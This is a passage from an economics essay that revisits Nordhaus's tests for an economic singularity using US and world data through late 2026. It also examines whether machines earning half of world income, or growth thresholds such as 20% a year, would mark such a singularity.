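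In the United States, capital per worker rose during most of the last century, while labour's share of income rose gradually from 1929 to 1980 and then fell. Using data for private business from 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.08 for the whole period, 0.93 up to 1965 and 1.19 after that. These estimates assume that new technology favoured neither capital nor labour. When he allowed for a steady bias towards one or the other, the estimate fell to 0.66 for the whole period and 0.83 after 1965. Income data alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

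Other research did not help much. Two 2014 studies estimated the elasticity at 0.7 for manufacturing and 1.25 for the whole economy. Nordhaus called this test ambiguous and derived no date from it.

He separately estimated how easily information capital replaces other inputs, based on how much its share of the capital stock rose as its price fell. This elasticity was above one from 1929 to 2015. After 2000 it was 1.25 for software but only 0.6 for computers, so computers had begun to lose share as they got cheaper. The method attributes every rise in share to lower prices, but businesses also bought more computers because the internet made them more useful, so the higher estimates may exaggerate how easily computers replace other inputs.

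The result of this test is still ambiguous. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves the test out of its tracker because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. Even a good estimate from past data might be a poor guide to AI, since it would measure how well earlier machines replaced workers. Nordhaus saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant.

### Productivity growth

If output growth speeds up without a matching increase in hours worked, output per hour must grow faster. In the model, total factor productivity (TFP) also grows faster, at a rate equal to capital's share of income multiplied by the rate at which capital improves. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, so with a capital share of 40%, TFP would grow by 4% a year, and faster as the share rose.

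Actual American TFP growth, measured by decade since 1890, looks like an upside-down U with its peak in the 1950s. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. In the model, that rate implies that capital was improving by only about 2.5% a year, a quarter of the rate in the simulation. Nordhaus judged this test negative. He also warned that a positive result would be weak evidence for a singularity, because productivity growth can rise for other reasons.

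Labour productivity has since recovered. The table gives the latest official figures for American businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
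| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but quarterly estimates are volatile. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate in early November, and the Bureau raised it by 1.3 percentage points about a month later. Growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the previous business cycle, but only slightly above the average since 1947. It has also been uneven, with output per hour over the latest year rising by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and falling by 0.1% in manufacturing.

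Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. If capital grows by 3% a year and earns 47% of income while hours stay constant, output per hour grows by 1.4% a year with no improvement in technology. TFP growth excludes this effect. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reported calculations by Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD. Mihov found that TFP did not explain the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that early figures for 2026 showed a fall in TFP. That was in July, before the strong third quarter. The Stanford tracker's July update showed no break from recent levels in either TFP growth or labour productivity growth.

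### Whether AI caused the upturn

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, thinks that AI has begun to raise productivity. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase", in which earlier investments produce returns. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker rates productivity growth as neutral evidence. The two positions are compatible because growth can double from a low level and still be within its historical range.

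Federal Reserve economists are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They point out that most firms still use AI little or not at all. But they completed most of their analysis in June, so it cannot explain the more recent figures.

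Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, takes a position in between. He told Feng that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than if it had kept growing at the previous cycle's 1.5% a year, so on Furman's estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of that extra 5%.

Furman thinks perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they hired people to explore it before knowing how to use it. That would fit the early part of a J-curve. He expects labour productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

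Even if Brynjolfsson is right, the upturn is far smaller than a singularity requires. Business output grew by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

### Capital's share of income

In the model, capital's share of income rises towards 100% as machines that can easily replace labour become more plentiful. Nordhaus measured this share from 1948 to 2015 as all income other than pay. It rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1990 and by close to half a point a year from 2000, so he counted this test as positive.

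To get a date, he used his simulation, in which growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. His preferred regression for the whole economy had the share rising by 0.47 points a year. From a starting point of about 40% in 2015,

(80 − 40)/0.47 ≈ 85 years

which gives 2100. The date moves by about 20 years either way depending on which years the regression includes. In his summary table, Nordhaus rounds the wait to 100 years.

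The trend has continued. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that pay had fallen to 52.9% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and to 52.7% in the third. The rest, 47.3%, is capital's share as Nordhaus defined it. If that share kept rising at his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, around 2096. The last eleven years of data have barely changed that date. This is only a rough update, because the 0.47 is for the whole economy and the 47.3% is for businesses outside farming.

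Nordhaus did not know why capital's share of income was rising. His measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties, and some of what self-employed people earn by working. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or to measurement errors. Profits also count as capital income, and profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in the latest year. Companies that raise their profit margins increase capital's share even if they install no new machines. The test would be more informative if it isolated income from machines.

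He also checked military spending, where governments have strong reasons to replace people with machines. The share of the American defence budget spent on pay had risen slightly over two decades, the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Capital compared with output

As an economy approaches a singularity, its stock of effective capital should grow faster and faster relative to output. With Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of effective capital to output is proportional to the fifth power of capital's share, so if the share doubled from 40% to 80%, the ratio would rise 32-fold.

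The actual ratio fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output throughout, but the gap narrowed from 6.4 percentage points a year in the first period to 3.9 in the last, and the equipment was too small a part of the total to raise the overall ratio. Nordhaus counted the test as negative and could not derive a date from it.

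The Stanford Digital Economy Lab excludes this test because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. In the late stages of the model, each machine produces more and more, so the number of machines falls relative to output. Nordhaus's prediction is about effective capital, which counts a machine as two if it is twice as good. The official figures he used adjust for quality, so his reading is defensible. But if the adjustments miss much of the improvement, the measured ratio could fall even as a singularity approached.

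Recent investment data show no clear sign of a general rise in capital. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of American output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Companies have been investing more in AI, while most other investment has not kept pace with the economy.

### Information capital and data centres

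Information capital should also become a larger part of the capital stock, and eventually almost all of it. Nordhaus measured the value of information-processing equipment and of intellectual property such as software and research.

| Share of private capital stock | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| – of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
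| Intellectual property | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| – of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Nordhaus counted the test as positive, mainly because of intellectual property. When he projected the 1960–2012 trend forward, information capital did not reach 80% within a century. The combined share of the two groups rose from 4.6% to 10.1%, or by 1.5% a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2150. But most of the increase came before 1990, and at the 1990–2012 pace, reaching 80% would take more than 400 years.

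The results of this test have become more positive since Nordhaus ran it. According to the Stanford tracker, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment has recovered to its level in the early 2000s, and the share of software and research in business assets has continued to rise. Nordhaus had been surprised to find the equipment share falling.

The increase comes from an investment boom. Furman puts spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment in them, at about 2.5% of American output, or $840 billion a year. That is already more than in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026.

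Higher prices may account for part of the rise in information capital's share, which statisticians calculate at current prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, found that demand from AI had been pushing up prices for two years, and Carollo and colleagues note large price increases for memory chips. In the model, information capital gains share while getting cheaper, because businesses buy so much more of it. A shortage that makes existing equipment more expensive would also raise the share, but would not bring a singularity closer. Higher prices cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power of AI chips per dollar has kept rising.

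Furman also estimated how much the boom has added to the economy. He used FRB/US, a Federal Reserve model, to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. About one percentage point of this was imported equipment, which adds to American investment but not to American production, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The gain was about 0.6% if it included the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, which encouraged people to spend more.

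The 0.3% gain is a one-time increase in the level of output. It built up over a little more than two years, so it added only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Furman expects spending to be 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, the gain will reach about 0.45% by the end of 2028.

This estimate covers only the demand that construction creates. It excludes any effect the data centres might have on productivity once they are running, which is what would matter for a singularity. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses and may understate effects. But even if the true effect were several times larger, it would still be ordinary growth from a construction boom, like those that railways and telecom networks produced.

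### Growth that the statistics may miss

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and that official statistics were not recording it. The argument is plausible because statisticians calculate real output by removing price increases from spending. If a phone gets much better but its price stays the same, they miss the improvement unless they adjust for quality. As of 2016, American statisticians made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones.

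Nordhaus's reply relies on the fact that businesses made 77% of American purchases of information technology in 2002. If an airline buys software that is far better than the statistics show, it will produce more from what appear to be the same inputs, and its measured productivity will rise. Hidden progress in computing should therefore appear as faster TFP growth in industries that use computers.

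He found no general pattern of this kind between 1987 and 2014 and judged the test negative. TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics, far faster than in any other industry. After 2000, growth slowed in 20 of the 34 industries he listed, including computers and electronics. Some of the industries that sped up most, such as oil and gas extraction, were not among those most associated with computing.

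Consumer purchases could still hide some growth. They amounted to about 2.5% of GDP, and Nordhaus considered the case where statisticians underestimated productivity growth for these products by 10% a year, which he thought was surely an upper limit. The 2017 draft puts the hidden growth at 0.025 percentage points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. The corrected figure is a quarter of the TFP growth he measured for 2000–2014. That is large enough to matter for judging how bad the productivity slowdown was, but far too small to hide an economic singularity.

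AI may have introduced new errors into the statistics. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians count such price increases as inflation, they understate the growth of output. Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the growth that the statistics miss, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add one to its tracker. If output were growing 20% a year while the statistics recorded 2.6%, they would be missing more than 17 percentage points of growth every year.

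### Which verdicts have changed

| Test | Verdict in 2017 | Date for 20% growth | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above one | Ambiguous | None | Still ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | None | Neutral; labour productivity has recovered to its long-run average |
| Rising capital share | Positive | About 2100 | Positive, with almost the same date |
| Accelerating capital–output ratio | Negative | None | Unclear |
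| Rising share of information capital | Positive | More than 100 years away | More strongly positive |
| Hidden growth | Negative | None | No new estimate |

Neither of the changes that favour a singularity is a sharp break. The full Stanford tracker covers 12 indicators, including several that Nordhaus did not use. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

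The tracker fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates how the indicator might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. It rates the evidence "strong" if the actual value is above 95% of the simulations. An indicator can therefore pass just by continuing to rise at its old pace. The two that passed, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, both continued earlier upward trends.

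### Objections to the method

Hanson commented on an early version of the tests in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias. He admired Nordhaus for stating a simple model and checking it, but pointed out that the data contradicted most of its predictions and that many other models of a singularity were possible. He asked whether anyone could find one that fitted better.

This criticism weakens the dates more than the general conclusion. If the model is wrong, we have no reason to expect growth of 20% when capital's share reaches 80%, and the year 2100 means very little. But the finding that productivity growth had not accelerated does not depend on the model. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper made the related complaint that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly recent data and an "opinionated" model of technological change.

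A straight-line extrapolation is also poorly suited to forecasting an acceleration, because capital's share does not rise at a constant pace in the model. For the share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's must rise sixfold, which requires a 7,776-fold increase in effective capital per worker (6 to the fifth power). If effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, this takes 94 years, close to Nordhaus's extrapolation. If it grows by 30% a year, it takes only 34. The extrapolation therefore assumes that the growth of effective capital will not speed up much, which is the point in dispute.

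Growth could also pass 20% well before capital's share reached 80%. In the model with a constant workforce, output growth equals capital's share multiplied by the growth of effective capital. At today's share of about 47%, effective capital growing by 42% a year would be enough. The whole capital stock, including buildings and vehicles, would have to improve or expand that fast, which is far beyond anything in the record. But a sudden advance in robotics or AI might cause this without the decades of warning in Nordhaus's simulation.

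Supporters of the extrapolation can also cite an argument from the online discussion that economic acceleration persists, so a stagnant economy is likely to stay stagnant for a while, and that this alone might delay a singularity by at least 20 to 40 years. Past persistence is reasonable evidence about an economy that works as it did before, but it is weaker evidence about what happens if machines become able to do work they could not do at all.

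Nordhaus gave an example of how abruptly removing the last worker could change productivity. When an airline cuts the pilots in a cockpit from two to one, output per pilot doubles. When it cuts them from one to zero, output per pilot becomes infinite. Statistics might therefore look unremarkable while most jobs still need someone, then change sharply when the last human task disappears.

The tests also cover only one route to faster growth, in which machines replace labour in production. Nordhaus knew of growth models in which existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more, but he left that mechanism out, so his tests may be late to detect a take-off that starts in AI research.

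Slow statistics would further delay a response that was already late. Productivity estimates can change by more than a percentage point within weeks, and the Stanford tracker uses one-year averages to smooth out such noise. If growth doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, then 12% and 24%, it would pass Nordhaus's threshold in the third year, perhaps before statisticians had established that the first increase was real.

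Another weakness is that the tests use only American data. The United States is a sensible place to look first because it has good statistics and several leading AI companies, but three quarters of the extra data-centre spending in Furman's estimate goes to imported equipment, which counts as the output of the countries that make it. A test for the whole world should include that output. The extra spending is around $440 billion a year, less than half a percent of world output, so including it would not change the result today.

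International data would put the date when capital's share reaches 80% much further away. Nordhaus cites a study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labour's share fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. The yearly decline was less than a third of what Nordhaus found for the United States since 2000. At the worldwide rate, capital's share would take about 300 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

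The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has added an indicator that might respond sooner, because it is meant to detect industries where machines make more machines with little human work. The lab traces each dollar that customers spend on a product back through the supply chain and calculates how much becomes income for private capital. If the share reached 100% for electronics, producing computers would require no paid labour at any stage, from mining to assembly. The lab's figures show that the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

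## When machines would earn half of world income

One proposal holds that the singularity has arrived, or at least passed its tipping point, when machines earn more than half of world income. From then on, buyers would pay more for machine services than for human work and everything else combined.

Hanson (2014) bet on similar numbers in *AI Boom Bet Offers*. He bet $1,200 against $100 that the American labour share, which had fallen from 64% to 58% in a decade, would not drop below 40% by 2025, and he won. He also offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56% of the American economy in 2012, would not pass 5%. Neither number measures what machines earn. The labour share can fall for many reasons besides automation, which Hanson did not then consider the main cause, and the hardware figure leaves out software and most other equipment.

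### Measuring what machines earn

A machine's earnings are what its owner receives for its use. If a haulage company leases a truck for $2,000 a month, the truck earns $2,000 a month. If the company owns the truck, those earnings are part of the company's profit, and statisticians have to estimate them. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that robots' effect on most workers will depend mainly on who owns the robots, so workers who held shares in their employers could do well even if machines earned most income.

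National accounts measure workers' pay but not machines' share of income. Economists usually treat everything other than pay as capital income, a category that combines several kinds of income. Anton Korinek, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, put capital's share at one third, the traditional textbook figure.

| Source of income | Example | In the machine share? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Lease payments on an aircraft, a robot or an AI chip | Yes |
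| Software | Licence fees for a design program | Yes |
| Buildings | Rent for an office block | No |
| Land | The extra rent for a site in a city centre | No |
| Natural resources | Royalties on an oilfield | No |
| Pure profit | What a patent lets a drug company charge above its costs | No |

Nordhaus notes that economy-wide capital income also includes a large component from owner-occupied homes. Machines therefore earn much less than the total capital share suggests.

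Economists can estimate what an asset earns from its price. Its owner expects the return that the money would have earned elsewhere, plus enough to cover the value the asset loses each year:

yearly earnings = value × (rate of return + yearly loss of value)

If investors want a 7% annual return, a $1,000 computer that loses 30% of its value in a year has to earn $370 that year, while a $1,000 plot of land that keeps its value has to earn only $70.

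This gives a rough machine share for the United States. In recent years American businesses have owned equipment worth roughly 30% of a year's output and software worth roughly 5%. Suppose that equipment loses 14% of its value a year and software 35%, and that investors want 7%:

equipment: 30% × (7% + 14%) = 6.3% of income

software: 5% × (7% + 35%) = 2.1% of income

The total is 8.4%, or about 9.5% if investors want a 10% return. The rush to equip data centres has probably added a little, so 10% is a fair round figure. This fits with Jones and Tonetti, who put computers at 3.0% of business income and software at about 2% of output. That leaves roughly half of the 10% for trucks, aircraft, factory machinery and everything else.

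Most of that tenth only replaces what wears out. After depreciation, machines earn 7% on assets worth 35% of output, or about 2.5% of income. This matters for forecasts like the one in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, in which intelligent machines vastly outnumber people but earn only their subsistence. Such machines could do nearly all the work and still have almost no net earnings. They would never reach a marker based on net earnings, so the machine share has to count earnings before depreciation.

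The price of a machine can also include pure profit. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $25,000, four fifths of what it must earn for its buyer covers the chipmaker's margin. A strict estimate would value machines at their production cost, and would put their share of world income below a tenth.

### How far the world is from half

The total capital share is already close to half, unlike the machine share. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, puts labour's share of world output at about 52%. Its definition, given in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), includes what self-employed people earn by working, which matters in countries where most people farm or trade for themselves.

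Labour's share of income has fallen slowly. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) quotes an ILO economist who said that output per worker grew by about 58% over two decades while labour income grew by 53%. The labour share therefore fell by about 3%, or between one and two percentage points. Nearly 40% of the fall came in 2020–2022, and Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline* (2024) names the pandemic as a key cause.

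In the United States, employees' pay fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) applies the figure to all workers, but the figure excludes the self-employed. Adding half a percentage point for their work would bring the total back above half. The remainder also includes sales taxes and tariffs, which are not capital income, so counting everything except employees' pay as machine income would wrongly date the singularity to 2026.

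Nordhaus's trend gives a later date. He had capital's share at about 40% in 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it reaches half after

(50 − 40)/0.47 ≈ 21 years

or around 2036. That is more than sixty years before it reaches the 80% at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. The recent pace has been faster. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the labour share of American business falling by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is 1.6% of the share itself, or about 0.9 percentage points, nearly twice his trend.

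The table applies the same arithmetic to other measures. The last row assumes, generously, that machines receive the whole of the yearly rise.

| What has to reach half | Starting level | Yearly rise (points) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| American income other than employees' pay | 50.4% in 2026 | – | Already passed |
| American capital share, business only | About 47% in 2026 | 0.47 | About 2032 |
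| American capital share, whole economy | 40% in 2015 | 0.47 | About 2036 |
| World capital share | 48% in 2024 | 0.08 | About 2050 |
| American machine share | 10% in 2026 | 0.47 | About 2110 |

There is no good estimate of the machine share for the whole world. It is probably no higher than the American share, because poorer countries tend to own less software and earn more from land and minerals.

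### What half would mean for growth

The growth equation in Nordhaus's model shows what a half share implies. Capital adds its share of income multiplied by the rate at which it improves and expands. If the workforce is constant and machines improve by 10% a year, then at a half share

growth of output = ½ × (10% + growth of the capital stock)

Growth is therefore at least 5% a year unless the capital stock shrinks. If the stock grows as fast as output, growth is 10%. Both rates would be extraordinary for a rich country, though well below 20%.

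Much of this result comes from the assumption that capital improves by 10% a year. American productivity growth early this century was consistent with capital improving by only about 2.5% a year. At that rate, if machines earned half of world income, growth would be between 1.25% and 2.5% a year, which is ordinary.

In the model, capital's share of income reaches half early. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, moving capital's share from 40% to 50% requires a 7.6-fold rise in effective capital per worker. Moving it from 50% to 80% requires a further 1,024-fold rise. If effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, the first step lasts about 21 years and the second about 73. Growth rises gradually throughout, with no abrupt change when capital's share reaches half.

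Models of automated research have a tipping point, but there is no reason it should be where capital earns half of income. Trammell and Korinek's two estimates for the whole economy put it at a capital share of about 40% or 67%. Capital here means only what people can produce more of, so it includes buildings but not land.

### Profits, rents and patient saving

The total capital share can rise for reasons other than more machinery, as the second quarter of 2026 shows. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the labour share of American business fell from 53.7% to 52.8% while corporate profits rose by 9%, or $400.9 billion at a yearly rate. That increase is about 1.2% of national output, more than enough to account for the fall. American companies did not install 9% more machinery in three months, so most of the extra profit must have come from something else, such as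 higher margins. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes of the longer-run decline in labour's share.

Housing can have the same effect. If a city blocks new building and rents double, landlords receive a larger share of income and labour a smaller one, even with no new machines. The machine share excludes both rents and pure profit, so these cases don't distort the marker if statisticians apply it strictly.

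Even by a strict measure, machines' share of world income could pass half without a jump in economic growth. Mookherjee and Ray, in *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor*, argue that labour's share can decline even without technical progress or rising profit margins. People can keep buying machines with their savings but cannot copy themselves, so machines take over more of the work as people save. This could happen slowly, with machines' share passing half only after several centuries of modest saving.

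### Machines that do most of the work and earn little

The opposite error is also possible, because abundant machines are cheap to hire. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes an economy in which capital's share of income stays constant, well below 100%, even as machines take over almost every task. Each newly automated task adds to what machines earn, but this can be offset because already automated tasks keep getting cheaper and people spend a shrinking share of their income on them.

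Suppose that production needs ten equally important tasks and that machines do nine of them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, spending on each task is proportional to the square root of its price. When all ten tasks cost the same, machines earn 90% of income. When the price of each machine task has fallen to 1/81 of the price of the human task, each receives a ninth as much spending as the human task, so machines earn exactly half of income. Further improvements in the machines would push their share below half, which would count as a retreat from the singularity by this marker.

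Landowners could also collect income that machines help to produce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that in a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can), land and energy would become the main constraints, because investment cannot create more of them. If they are scarce enough, their owners might earn most of the income while machines do all the work.

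### Labour's share under full automation

Models of full automation usually have labour's share falling towards zero. Trammell, in the essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, finds this in almost any economic model, although wages themselves may rise or fall. One of his examples has output of

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where AK is effective capital and BL is effective labour. When both equal 1, output is 4 and each side earns half. When effective capital rises to 100, output rises to 121 and the wage becomes 5.5 times as high, but labour's share falls to 9%. In other cases investors move money from tools into robots that work alone, and wages fall. A machine share above half therefore does not reveal whether workers are getting richer or poorer.

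Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a limit on labour's share once AGI exists. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts, which does not. If only people did some bottleneck work, it would hold everything else back and its price would soar until automating it paid. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, a worker is worth at most the computing power needed to do the same job, so labour's share cannot exceed

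computing equivalent of all human work / (that amount + all machine computing)

which falls towards zero as machine computing grows.

He estimates the world's machine capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains come to roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, so machine computing would have to grow roughly 100,000-fold to ten-million-fold before machines were certain to earn half of world income. At 50% growth a year, that would take 28 to 40 years. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth of AI chip capacity since 2022, it would take only 10 to 14 years, but growth that fast depends on spending increases that cannot continue. Both ranges also assume that AI can do every kind of work by then and needs no more computing than a brain does.

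Even so, growth in Restrepo's model never explodes. In the basic version, output ends up growing at the same rate as computing. If computing grows by 50% a year when machines earn half of income, output grows by about 25%, which passes the 20% threshold. If computing grows by 3% a year, labour's share still falls towards zero, but the economy ends up growing by only 3%. If AI also does the scientific research, technology improves faster too, at a pace set by the growth of computing. This raises growth but doesn't make it explode.

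Restrepo accepts that people may value the human touch, but he thinks enough computing can make up for its absence. Few parents would refuse a superhuman doctor for their sick child just because it was not a person. However, people value some services because a human performs them. More people pay to watch humans play chess than to watch programs, although the programs play far better.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for such services could keep labour's share high. Let a consumer's well-being be

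u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. People can live well with no human services at all, which add at most 1 to a possible 10. But there are only so many workers, while machines can multiply, and each further batch of machine-made goods is worth less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the consumer, labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machines would pass half of income, peak at 91% and then fall back.

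Standard models tend to miss this because they treat everything the economy makes as a single "output", which people either consume or turn into capital. In these models, labour's share can stay high only if people remain essential both for building machines and for making what consumers want. But if robots build robots and audiences still want human musicians, capital can grow quickly while labour still limits consumption.

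Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero. One reason is that natural resources, patented goods and historical artefacts will stay scarce, as human services will, and armies and lawyers may want ever more machines because their rivals have more. A second reason is that human services take up the customer's time. Once machine-made entertainment is good enough, people might choose it over a human concert even if the concert were free.

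The main argument is that inventors keep finding new uses for whatever is plentiful. The invention of cars and telephones would have disproved an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from over 50% of American soft drink sales in 1940 to under 20% as rivals introduced new drinks. Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and that capital goods have become relatively cheap. Both should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell because people found more uses for capital.

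These comparisons support a decline better than a fall to zero. Coca-Cola lost ground to similar drinks, whereas a machine cannot, by definition, supply a performance by a human. But the present market for human performance is small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output, and pay in that sector makes up less than 0.6%. Labour could keep half of income only if people moved a huge part of their spending to such services. Star performers might also take most of that money, leaving nearly everyone else with low pay even if labour's share stayed high.

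Even if labour's share of income falls to zero, machines would not necessarily earn all the income. Several of the scarce goods that Forethought lists, such as land, minerals and patents, are capital but not machines. If those goods earned 60% of income, machines would still earn less than half.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An economic singularity could happen without machines earning half of world income, because a smaller share can produce the same growth if machines multiply fast enough. If other inputs stay constant, economic growth of 20% a year requires effective machines to grow by 40% a year when they earn half of income, and by 67% a year when they earn 30%. AI chip capacity has recently grown faster than either rate, though chips are only a small part of all machines.

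Machines earning half of world income would not be sufficient for a singularity either. If their stock grew by only 3% a year, they would add just 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. Slow saving or slow growth in computing could keep growth that low, even if the machine share were measured correctly.

If people spend most of their money on human services, machine-made goods can become abundant without machines earning half of world income or growth statistics showing the abundance. Suppose people spend 90% of their money on human services, whose supply is fixed, and 10% on machine-made goods, whose supply grows by 50% a year. Measured growth is then only 5%, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending.

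*The Economic Singularity* (2026) proposes a different marker, the end of unsubsidised paid jobs for people. This marker can also diverge from income shares. In mid-2026, the largest economies were close to full employment just as pay in the United States was falling below half of national income.

The machine share of income is more useful when multiplied by the growth rate of effective machines, because the product estimates how much machines add to economic growth. If machines earn a tenth of income and grow by 5% a year, they add half a percentage point to annual growth. If they earned a quarter of income and grew by 40% a year, they would add ten points, long before their share reached half.

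## Growth thresholds, market prices and forecasts

Several writers have named a growth rate or doubling time that they would take as the start of an economic singularity, or something close to it. Statisticians can check such a threshold only after the growth has happened. Bond prices and forecasts depend on what people expect, so they could change years earlier.

### Thresholds on one scale

Nordhaus sets his threshold at growth of 20% a year and Davidson at 30%. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy notes that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defines "transformative AI" similarly, as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year. Paul Christiano's marker is instead a complete four-year period in which world output doubles, before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Hanson's extrapolation from farming and industry has output doubling every week or two.

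For comparison, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world economic growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, according to Hou (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* ("IMF: world growth down to 3.1% from last year, inflation risk returns"). The IMF thinks AI investment is supporting demand, but that it is not yet clear whether AI will raise productivity.

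The last column of the table shows how long before its final date a hyperbola would reach each level, using Roodman's B of 0.55.

| Level | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years | 59 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% on average | 4 years | 8.6 |
| Nordhaus | 20% | 3.8 years | 9.1 |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | 6.1 |
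| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 2.2 |
| Hanson | Millionfold or more | 1.3–2.3 weeks | – |

The choice between 20% and 30% matters little on such a curve, because growth climbs from one to the other in three years.

Christiano's marker mainly tests how sudden a take-off is. Suppose growth has been 3% a year and the growth rate then doubles every year, to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. Output rises about 2.2-fold over those four years, so it completes a four-year doubling before it doubles in any single year. If the growth rate instead quadruples every year, to 12%, 48% and 192%, people have much less time to react. Output then doubles within the third year, after rising only 1.8-fold over the previous four years.

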